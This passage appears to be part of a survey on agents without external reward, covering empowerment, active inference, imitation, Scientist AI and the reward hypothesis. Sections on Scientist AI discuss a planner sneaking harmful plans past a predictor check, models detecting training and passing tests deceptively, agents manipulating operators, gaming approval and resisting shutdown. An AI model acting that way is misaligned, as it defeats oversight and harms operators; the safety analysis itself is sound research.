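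The conclusion does not follow, because a divergence of zero means that the approximation is exact, and the quantity it approximates can still be small. Suppose the agent on the grid receives a reward only while it stands in the corner. It learns to stay there and the divergence falls to zero, but it has only 1.58 bits when it could have had 2.32. Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their claim with an agent that must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward and prefers the one with more options. This fairly describes an agent with an added bonus for empowerment. For agents that maximise only reward, the older explanation still applies, since control is useful for obtaining most rewards.

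### An agent that picks its goals by the control they bring

Thomas Ringstrom has built a theory of agency around empowerment. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that has a simulated body and dies if it neglects internal states such as hydration. The agent receives no reward. It plans how to reach various goals, calculates how much empowerment it would have after reaching each one, and pursues the goals that bring the largest gain. Death would end its control over everything, so it avoids death without being told to.

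The planning half takes a goal and a set of constraints. For each state x, it computes the highest probability κ(x) of achieving the goal without violating a constraint:

κ(x) = max over a of [ f·c + (1 − f)·c · Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

Here f is the probability that action a achieves the goal at once, and c is the probability that it violates no constraint. The agent either succeeds now, or violates no constraint and succeeds later. When several actions are equally likely to succeed, it chooses the fastest.

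This looks much like reinforcement learning, with f·c in place of the reward and (1 − f)·c in place of the discount factor. But in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025), the agent also computes the probability of ending up in each place at each time. An ordinary value function compresses all this into one number, from which the agent cannot work out whether it will be dying of thirst when it arrives. With these probabilities, the agent can join one plan to the next and follow the effects on its body.

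Ringstrom and Schrater's main example is a simulated honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain. The badger needs a key to get through, and a sleeping bear guards it. The badger must fetch the key before the honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear, and it must stop to drink along the way. Each move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time. The plan the researchers show has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of violating a constraint. Because the agent keeps these events separate, a person can see where the plan is likely to fail.

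To choose among goals, the agent compares its empowerment before and after each plan:

best plan = the plan with the highest expected value of E(state afterwards) − E(state now)

This E counts whole plans as actions, so it covers outcomes much further ahead than a count of single moves does. If an agent can bring about 4 different outcomes without a key and 16 with one, the key is worth log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In Ringstrom and Schrater's simulation, the key had value only near the door when E was calculated over three single moves, but everywhere on the map when it was calculated over whole plans. Ringstrom also explains emotions in terms of empowerment, in a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025). The panic of losing a passport, for example, is a sudden drop in empowerment on this account, because the traveller can no longer go abroad or get home.

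The agent receives no numerical reward. But the starting empowerment is the same for every plan, so subtracting it does not change which plan is best, and the agent is looking for the state with the highest empowerment, E. For a fixed model of the world, E is therefore a utility function on states. Ringstrom and Schrater would answer that a utility function does not explain why anything has value, whereas their account derives value from what the agent can do, and that value changes as the agent learns new skills. This difference is real, but it concerns where the utilities come from. Self-preservation is weaker evidence against reward, because *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that surviving in an environment reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward function.

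The planning half can serve any purpose that people can state as a goal with constraints, but the half that chooses goals cannot. In the honey badger example, Ringstrom and Schrater supplied the goal of taking honey to a friend. If the badger chose its own goals by empowerment, it would have no reason to hand over the honey unless doing so gave it new options. People could arrange for useful work to give the agent new options, much as wages do for employees. But the agent would then do the work only for those options, and would take any easier way of getting them.

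### What the measures have in common with human play

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested whether objectives of this kind resemble what people do when they play. They recorded existing agents and calculated afterwards how well each had done on every objective, rather than training a new agent for each objective. Of the seven agents, one acted at random, one did nothing, one was trained on the game's score, and four used one of two curiosity methods, with or without the score. They ran all seven on Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of them on a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. This gave 26 pairs of agent and game and about 2.1 billion time steps.

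To make the calculations feasible, they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. Their measure of similarity to humans was the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. The correlations across the 26 pairs were:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
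| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The variety of what an agent saw predicted its similarity to people better than its score did. Entropy and information gain were almost interchangeable here, with a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment was more distinct, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.55 with the other two. Matusch and colleagues also defined empowerment differently from Klyubin, measuring how much control the agents used rather than how much they had.

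Twenty-six points is a small sample, and the agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure, which tends to raise all the correlations. The choice of images also mattered. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain, probably because it kept swinging the camera. Nobody knew what instructions the human players had received.

For *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues collected their own human data by having 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making tools, also had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain showed no such relation. A player can gain information by trying every button in every situation, even though most of the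 buttons do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents should seek variety early on and control later.

The two sets of results disagree less than they appear to. Matusch and colleagues added up information over an agent's whole life and asked whether agents saw what people see. Lidayan and colleagues averaged it over each player's transitions and asked which people explored well. Neither comparison shows that a designer should train agents on these measures. In Crafter, the agent trained to maximise entropy achieved less entropy than the agent trained on a hand-written reward for achievements, and nobody trained an agent on empowerment. Adults outscored both curiosity-driven agents on every measure of exploration.

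People may also choose specific goals, which none of these formulas describes. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often named a goal, such as getting some stone, unlocked far more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). This is only a hint, because the sample is so small. But a general taste for variety or control does not explain why a child who says "I need meat" has picked that particular outcome.

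### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference gives the agent particular outcomes to aim for. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act to keep their observations close to what their model of the world predicts. The agent has beliefs about hidden states, such as whether the floor is dirty, and about the observations that each state produces. It also has a distribution that assigns high probability to the observations it prefers. *Modulation Of Viability Signals For Self-regulatory Control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) notes that in reinforcement-learning tasks this distribution replaces reward.

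The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G = E[−log₂ P(observation)] − E[information gain about hidden states]

The first part is high when a plan leads to observations that P treats as improbable. The second part is the curiosity of Orseau's later agent. (Researchers normally use natural logarithms, which only changes the units.)

Suppose a cleaning robot's P gives a clean floor a probability of 0.9 and a dirty floor 0.1. The surprisal, −log₂ P, is then 0.15 bits for a clean floor and 3.32 for a dirty one. If the robot stays in a room that it knows to be clean, G is 0.15. If it looks into a second room, which is equally likely to be clean or dirty, the expected surprisal is 1.74 and the information gain is 1 bit, so G is 0.74. Staying has the lower G, so the robot stays. A less lopsided P makes the robot more willing to explore. With probabilities of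 0.7 and 0.3, G is 0.51 for staying and 0.13 for looking, so the robot looks into the second room.

Critics say that the logarithm of P is just a reward under another name, and they are right about the first part of the formula. If r is any reward on a finite list of observations and P is proportional to 2 to the power r, then log₂ P equals r minus a constant, and the first part ranks plans of equal length exactly as expected reward does. For the robot, a clean floor is worth log₂ 9, or 3.17, more than a dirty one. Hayashi and Takahashi likewise exponentiate AIXI's expected returns to turn them into probabilities when they recast it as an agent that minimises free energy.

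The reply is that the second part, the information gain, depends on what the agent already believes, so no reward on observations can reproduce all of G. One plan leaves a 10% chance of a dirty floor, and the robot's sensor will then show whether the floor is dirty. The plan's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47, and its information gain is also 0.47, so G is 0. The robot prefers this plan to one that makes the floor clean for certain, for which G is 0.15. Expected reward cannot rank the plans this way, because a gamble's expected reward always lies between the rewards of its outcomes. The preference also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition.

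So the reply succeeds, but it defends a questionable advantage. The robot accepts a one-in-ten chance of dirt because its designer gave dirt a probability of one in ten. The designer can prevent this by lowering that probability to one in a million, but then the robot's preferences far outweigh its curiosity, and it behaves almost exactly as if it were maximising a reward.

A designer can give an active inference agent a purpose by writing it into P. The agent then has the same problem as one driven by reward, because putting tape over the dust sensor still produces observations that are likely under P. The designer could define the preferences over hidden states instead, but would then again have to describe a good state of the world.

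Agents can also learn their preferences from experience, and Ovalle and Lucas explored an agent that learns P this way. This saves the designer some work, but what the agent comes to prefer depends heavily on which experiences it learns from. For example, a robot that learned to prefer whatever it had usually seen would keep a house dirty if it had usually seen the house dirty.

Li avoids this by fixing one general preference in advance. The agent predicts its next sensations, and a formula gives an action credit if the errors in these predictions shrink afterwards, compared with doing nothing. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises the agent's estimate of this credit, which serves as a reward although the environment supplies none. In a task that requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent scored an average of 243, against 81 for an agent rewarded for its prediction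 errors and 9 for one with no reward at all. Balancing suits this preference because a steady pole is easier to predict than a falling one. The agent also learned to deliver a simulated taxi's passenger 99.9% of the time, though it is less obvious why the same preference should teach this. When Li reversed the sign of the formula, all of the agent's top-ranked actions changed. To make the taxi do a different job in the same streets, someone would have to change the formula or add a goal to it.

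## Agents that act on demonstrations and predictions

An agent that seeks information or control does what people want only when doing so serves its own objective. Some researchers have instead tried to derive the agent's purpose from people without turning it into a reward. The agent can copy what a competent person does, or it can predict what people would want done and do that.

### Copying an expert

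Imitation learning starts from a record of states s and the actions a that an expert took in them. Training adjusts the agent's policy π to make those actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

The loss would be 0 if the policy gave every recorded action a probability of 1. Computing the loss requires no reward, because the expert's action serves as the correct answer in each state.

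The record of an expert's demonstrations covers only the states the expert visited, and a small mistake can take the agent outside them. Suppose a robot learns to carry a tray through the house by copying its owner. On the owner's route, it makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. After a mistake, it is somewhere the owner never went, and suppose it then gets every later step wrong. It averages 4.9 wrong steps on a journey of 100 steps and 18.8 on a journey of 200. If it recovered at once from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the journey therefore doubles the errors if the robot recovers at once and nearly quadruples them if it never recovers. Real agents usually fall between these extremes.

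An expert could tell the agent what to do in each unfamiliar state, but this takes a lot of the expert's time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, instead let language-model agents try their own actions during training. At each state in the expert's record, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. A program carries out each one and records the state that follows. For example, entering an impossible date on a flight-booking site leads to a page with an error message.

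They used these records in two ways:

- In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the text of the next state from the current state and the action. Ordinary imitation learning then trains the same network on the expert's actions.
- In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action is better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action. In a shopping task, it might explain that a red shirt matches the request but costs more than the customer's limit.

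Zhang and colleagues tested three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in eight environments that cover household tasks, science experiments, travel planning, tool use, search and websites. Both methods beat imitation learning in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The largest model had these success rates, in per cent, on five of the tasks:

| Task | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
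|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| General website use | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gain was larger on household tasks unlike those in training, where success fell to 63.3% with imitation but only to 78.1% with world modelling. We would expect this if the method helps agents cope with states the expert never visited. Seeing the results of the alternatives seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. When the model wrote explanations without trying any alternatives, its success at shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

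Three of the environments could supply a reward, and in these Zhang and colleagues followed each kind of training with the same amount of reinforcement learning. Agents that had learned from their own actions generally finished ahead of those that had only imitated demonstrations. Their lead grew on the household tasks, and they never fell behind on the others. Agents given reinforcement learning with no earlier training on the tasks did worst. The researchers therefore present their methods as preparation for reinforcement learning, for use where rewards are not yet available.

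Both methods train the network to predict text, and neither replaces reward with a learned score of how well the agent is doing. The agent learns what to aim for from the expert, and self-reflection always treats the expert's action as better than the alternatives. This is wrong when an alternative would have worked just as well, which happens more often as the number of alternatives grows. The experiments also go only one step off the expert's path, so the agent learns what a mistake leads to but sees no example of how to recover from it.

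### Scoring principles and progress

Shan Yang's *prescriptive policy learning* gives the agent advice about how to behave in any state, including states that no expert visited. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, argues that a reward squeezes everything the designer knows about a task into one number, which the agent must then decode through long trial and error. In Yang's method the designer chooses a key quantity q, such as a lunar lander's speed of descent, and writes a formula for the value q̃ that it should have in each state. An action's score is the amount by which it brings q closer to this target:

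δ(s, a) = expected value of [½(q̃(s) − q(s))² − ½(q̃(s) − q(s′))²]

If the lander is falling at 3 metres per second and should be falling at 1, an action that slows it to 2 scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An action that slows it to exactly 1 scores 2, the maximum. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

In a simulated lunar lander without wind, the agent reached a 90% success rate after about 20,000 steps, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the usual reward, took 520,000. With a robot arm under gravity and random disturbances, the agent succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the better of two reward-trained agents.

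Here a score written by the designer replaces reward. Yang acknowledges that the score is still a single number, but the agent does not add it up over time. It judges each action only by its immediate effect, as a reinforcement learner would with γ set to 0. This matters, because when Yang gave PPO the same score as an ordinary reward, PPO landed successfully only 0.1% of the time. A likely reason is that an agent gains score when it closes a gap between q and its target, but loses none when the target moves and opens a gap. An agent that adds up the score can therefore benefit from situations in which the target keeps moving.

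An agent that ignores the future needs someone else to plan for it, and Yang's formulas supply much of that planning. The lander's formulas use its engine power and the strength of gravity to slow it down in time to land. The comparison with PPO therefore partly reflects the extra information Yang gave the agent. The agent still learned something not in the formulas, since a simple controller that applied them directly to the disturbed arm succeeded at most 59% of the time.

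In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) get an agent's reward from videos instead of a formula. They shuffle the frames of an expert's video, except the opening frame, and train a vision-language model to recover the order. They then freeze the model and use it to score an agent. Every 15 steps, the model receives the agent's recent frames in shuffled order and predicts the original sequence. The agent's reward is the rank correlation between the predicted order and the true one. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the prediction is 1, 2, 4, 3, the reward is 0.8, and if the prediction is exactly backwards, it is −1. The idea is that the frames are easy to order when the agent is making progress the way an expert does.

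On three levels of the puzzle game *Catrap*, agents trained this way succeeded 100%, 72% and 32% of the time. Agents rewarded only for finishing the level managed 50%, 7% and 20%, probably because they so rarely finished one by chance. On a level of *Kirby*, however, the first group succeeded 7% of the time and the second 40%. When the judging model had been trained only on videos of a robot arm, agents trained with it still completed the same three *Catrap* levels 100%, 87% and 53% of the time, although these averages come from only three runs.

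Maksyuta and colleagues call this control "reward-free" because the game supplies no reward, but the agent still accumulates a learned score as it would an ordinary reward. The score also has the weaknesses of a reward. It measures whether events look like progress, so on robot-arm tasks it sometimes favoured plausible movements that failed. When the researchers scored very short stretches of video, a sequence that went forwards and then backwards kept earning reward.

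### Asking which action people will judge best

Another proposal replaces the score with a question. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict text and then to answer questions. Include questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, such as the temperature four months ahead, so that the model learns to predict the world as well as what people say about it.
2. Whenever the agent has to act, give the model the latest observation and a description in words of what the operator wants. Ask which action people will judge best in hindsight.
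3. Carry out the answer.
4. After some time has passed, work out which action was best and add it to the training data. A jury made up of earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer must first agree, almost unanimously, that the new example is correct and safe.

The main motive is to leave the agent with no reward signal to tamper with. The proposal still involves utility, because it defines "best" as the highest expected value of what the operator wants, given what the model could work out in the time available. The model has to estimate the utility function to answer, though nobody has to write it down.

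### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has developed a more cautious design with colleagues. They call it Scientist AI, and it separates prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence, no goals and few affordances. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it would work:

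1. A program rewrites the training data as true statements. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website said in 2025 that the Earth is flat".
2. For every recorded claim, the predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. People can then ask it what is true instead of what somebody would say.
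3. Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from a broad starting assumption and the fixed data. It may not use any signal that depends on what happens after the predictor's answers go out, including how accurate they turn out to be. Bengio and colleagues call such training "consequence-invariant".
4. For a hard question, a second component proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of an argument. The predictor assigns each a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements.
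5. Before releasing an answer, an outer program asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it does not. If releasing the answer raises the odds of harm too much, the program withholds it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit even with this check in place:

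P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, we group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior and take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because a predictor can cause a difficult harm only by underestimating danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and few patterns of error do this. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. The proof takes only a few lines once we grant that C exists, so the argument depends on these two expectations, and nobody has measured R or C. The case for a tiny R seems weaker, because a neural network uses the same weights for every question and one flaw could therefore produce thousands of coordinated errors.

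The design is also some way from a working system. Bengio and colleagues state what the program in step 1 must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio launched to build Scientist AI, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

### The card test

Both proposals need a predictor that does not choose its answers for their effects. In one suggested test, a tester with an ordinary pack of cards asks the model whether the card they put on the table will be a heart. The tester promises to put down the queen of hearts if the model answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no".

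Answering "yes" guarantees that the card is a heart, so "yes" is always correct. Answering "no" leaves a 25% chance of a heart, so "no" is correct 75% of the time. A system that steers the outcome to make its answer correct says "yes", but a system that only predicts is supposed to say "no", because it expects to say "no", in which case the card is random and probably not a heart.

But this assumes that the predictor already expects to say "no". If it gives probability p to answering "yes", then

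P(heart) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.75p

The chance of a heart is more than one half whenever p is above one third. A predictor with no idea whether it will say "yes" has a p of 0.5, so it puts the chance of a heart at 62.5% and answers "yes" without trying to steer anything. A model that imitates people might also say "yes", because a sensible person who wanted to be right would. Saying "yes" is therefore weak evidence of steering.

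A model's "no" is weak evidence that what the test looks for is absent. The model may not believe the tester's promise, may be pursuing something other than a correct answer, or may recognise the test and give the answer that passes. Because of this last possibility, the test is meant for checking training methods, not very capable models. Developers would train a model of roughly human ability, ask it many questions of this kind, and use the same method on a stronger model only if the weaker one passed. This assumes that the weaker model has no reason to hide anything and that the stronger one will turn out the same way.

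Researchers at LawZero have found that even fairly small language models can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could tell when it is in training. Such a model might behave differently in training and in use, which would make tests of its behavior less informative.

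### Predictions that make themselves true

In the card test, either answer can be the right prediction for a model that expects to give it. Bengio and colleagues define a consistent prediction as one that the predictor would still make after taking into account the effect of releasing it:

q = Q(heart, given that the system releases q)

Suppose the tester looks for the queen of hearts whenever the reported probability is above one half, and otherwise draws at random. Then both 1 and 0.25 are consistent answers. Some questions have no consistent answer, and for these the system can report the number that comes closest.

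Without the ban on feedback from released answers, training could score those answers by the usual logarithmic rule. The average loss would then be 0 for reporting 1 and 0.81 bits for reporting 0.25, so training would favour predictors that control the card. Training on fixed data removes this pressure, but somebody still has to choose between 1 and 0.25. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the outer program, which might pick the answer with the lower predicted harm. That rule is a preference about outcomes, but people can read it in the program and change it.

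The hindsight proposal has a harder version of the problem. Suppose an action would harm the operator and also convince the operator that it was right. If the model names this action, the agent carries it out and the prediction comes true. The suggested remedy is to train the model on similar situations, such as a game that it can win either fairly or by exploiting a bug, and always mark the fair move as best. It is not known whether a model would extend this lesson from games to the manipulation of its operator, and, as acknowledged in the proposal, the examples might not cover enough cases.

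### Goals and errors learned from people

Human writing is full of people who want to survive, win arguments and gain influence, and a model that learns to continue such writing may pick up the same drives. Scientist AI is designed to avoid this by distinguishing facts from claims. The predictor treats a sentence in which somebody begs not to die as evidence about that person, and tries to explain it. For the same reason, the design does not start from an existing language model. The distinction works only if the predictor learns to treat questions about truth differently from questions about what people say, even on subjects where it has seen almost only opinions. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise that experiments have to check. The hindsight proposal has no comparable protection, because it begins with ordinary training on human text.

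Human judgement also limits what the hindsight proposal can achieve, because an agent that searches for the action people will consider best in hindsight may find one that only looks good. A person cleaning a room would seldom think of a way to make it look spotless while ruining the floor underneath. An agent that considers thousands of actions and picks the one with the best predicted verdict is much more likely to find one, if the owner will never look under the carpet. It then has the same problem as an agent rewarded with the owner's approval. The arguments for the proposal, that what people will consider best in hindsight differs little from what is actually best and that acting on this verdict is no less safe than deciding without AI, do not take this search into account.

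Scientist AI avoids this particular problem by predicting whether a harm will occur, even if nobody would notice it. But someone has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A weaker definition is enough for their system because the system uses it only to block answers.

### When the system carries out the answers

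A model that outputs an action, receives the result and then outputs the next action is choosing actions based on its history, as a policy does. If the agent always carries out these actions, the combined system is itself an agent that pursues whatever goal the operator described, even if the model is called a predictor and has no goals of its own.

An agent guided by predicted human verdicts would behave differently from a reward-maximising agent when its task conflicts with what people would accept. Resisting shutdown might help an agent finish its work, but a model that predicts human verdicts would not recommend resisting if people would condemn it afterwards. This protection disappears if the agent can change the verdict or prevent people from giving one.

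Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which an outer program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before any consequential step. People can then inspect the part of the system that contains the goal, and the predictor has no incentive to approve a plan.

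The planner could still get harmful plans past the check by submitting many of them. If the predictor misses one harmful plan in 1,000, a planner that submits 5,000 different harmful plans will get about five approved. A planner that learns from each refusal could get more approved by looking for the kinds of danger that the predictor underestimates. The safety bound does not cover this case because it concerns harm that originates in the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

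## Can every agent be redescribed as maximising reward?

Agents that seek information, copy their owners or act on predictions may receive no reward from outside. A sceptic can argue that they still maximise some reward, because for any behaviour, somebody can write down a reward that makes it the best choice. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what the reward can be a function of, and on whether it must match only what the agent does or also how the agent ranks its other options.

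### Sutton's hypothesis and a stronger one

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximising the expected total of "a received scalar signal", the reward (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that perception, language and every other ability that makes up intelligence can be understood as a means of maximising reward. They grant that a designer could induce any behaviour with a reward made for the purpose, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. Their hypothesis is that a simple reward in a complex world will also produce abilities that nobody rewarded. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.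 They also cite AlphaZero, a program that discovered new openings in Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

An article on the technology site TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and says Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2022 reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, argues that a single number leaves out important aspects of intelligence that several separate rewards can capture. The charge of vagueness seems about half right. AlphaZero is specific evidence, but a board game is much simpler than the world the thesis describes. Language models learned most of their language ability by predicting human text, so maximising reward is not the only way to acquire it, though it could still be sufficient.

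Even if reward could produce every ability, there might be goals that no reward expresses, so Sutton's hypothesis needs its own test.

### When a reward exists

Bowling and colleagues worked out what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of finite histories and of gambles between histories. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a utility function u on histories represents it, and we can turn u into a reward by paying the agent for each change in utility:

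r(step, after history h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is the same for every policy. So a reward always exists for preferences of this kind, but computing it may require a record of everything that has happened so far.

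Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two continuations A and B, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In plain words, putting the same experience in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but may not reverse it. The amount of shrinkage may depend on the experience but not on the futures.

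A taste for variety violates this condition. Someone may generally prefer pizza to curry, but prefer curry after eating pizza for lunch. The lunch is the same in both futures, yet it reverses the preference between them.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the usual return, except that the discount may vary from step to step, so the result covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever.

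### Taking the same action in both states

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found goals that no Markov reward can express. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward for Bob, who will maximise it. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are finite runs of states and actions. Each kind includes tasks that Alice cannot convey, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

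We can prove a small version of this. An environment has two states, Left and Right, and two actions, 1 and 2, and the agent keeps visiting both states whatever it does. The goal is to take the same action in both states. Suppose some reward on states and actions makes both constant policies optimal.

1. "Always 1" is optimal, so an agent that takes action 1 in either state and then continues optimally gets the best value available from that state.
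2. "Always 2" is optimal, so the same is true of action 2.
3. Each action is therefore optimal in each state.
4. An agent that takes action 1 in Left and action 2 in Right never loses any value, so its policy is optimal too. So is the policy that does the reverse.

The reward cannot favour the constant policies over the mixed ones. If the environment simply alternates between Left and Right, we can see this by adding up the rewards for one round trip:

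- The constant policies earn r(Left, 1) + r(Right, 1) and r(Left, 2) + r(Right, 2).
- The mixed policies earn r(Left, 1) + r(Right, 2) and r(Left, 2) + r(Right, 1).

The two constant policies together earn the same four rewards as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both earn more than each mixed policy. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies both Right rewards by the same factor. Alice therefore cannot convey the goal in this environment, even if the two acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value.

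Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task or show that none exists.

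In the two-state case, a reward can express the goal if the state includes the agent's previous action. The reward is 1 for repeating that action and 0 for changing it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that reward machines, which give the reward function a small memory, can express a two-state ranking that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on sequences of events, can also express that ranking, but it cannot express some others that Markov rewards can.

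In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same history and earn the same reward, so memory does not help. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption.

### Several objectives, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which a reward must rank every policy correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the designer needs the reward to rank the others correctly too. They prove that Markov rewards fail this test for most goals of three kinds.

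A single reward can capture a goal with several objectives only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of them. It therefore cannot capture a goal that gives one objective absolute priority over another, or one that maximises whichever objective is doing worst.

Caution is also hard to redescribe as maximising reward. An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. An economist would model a more cautious agent by transforming the returns, for example by taking their square roots. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can give these transformed returns for all trajectories. This is because two Markov rewards that rank every trajectory in the same order have returns that differ only by a constant and a positive factor.

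The remaining kind concerns what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But no single reward on states and actions does this in every environment, because the same state may allow a return in one environment and not in another.

An earlier version of this work was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The later title is fairer, because Sutton's wording does not limit the reward to the latest step. A reward that depends on earlier steps can make an agent cautious if it is zero until the task ends and then equals the square root of the total. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Silver and colleagues rightly list risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent, since the environment that supplies their reward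 may respond to the whole history.

Some goals cannot be expressed as maximising reward, even with perfect memory. Suppose a robot has time to clean either Ann's room or Bob's, and its goal is to maximise the smaller of their two expected benefits. Choosing either room for certain scores 0, because the other person gets nothing. Choosing at random scores one half, because each person's expected benefit is one half. But if the history records only which room the robot cleaned, the expected utility of choosing at random must lie between the utilities of the two results, so no utility function on these histories can rank it above both. The goal therefore violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a goal that sets a minimum for the expected total of a second reward also violates it.

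### Should goals meet the five conditions?

A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that goals which violate the conditions are irrational. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this is always so. (The other two "dogmas" are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents, and its habit of treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution.)

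Their main example concerns completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable at all, and that perhaps a walk on the beach and a breakfast aren't either. Someone exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the walk if it came with an extra euro, so a person who still could not rank them was never indifferent. No single utility function describes that person's attitude.

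The Allais paradox counts against the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of a million. A curved utility function for money can represent ordinary caution, but it cannot reproduce this pattern.

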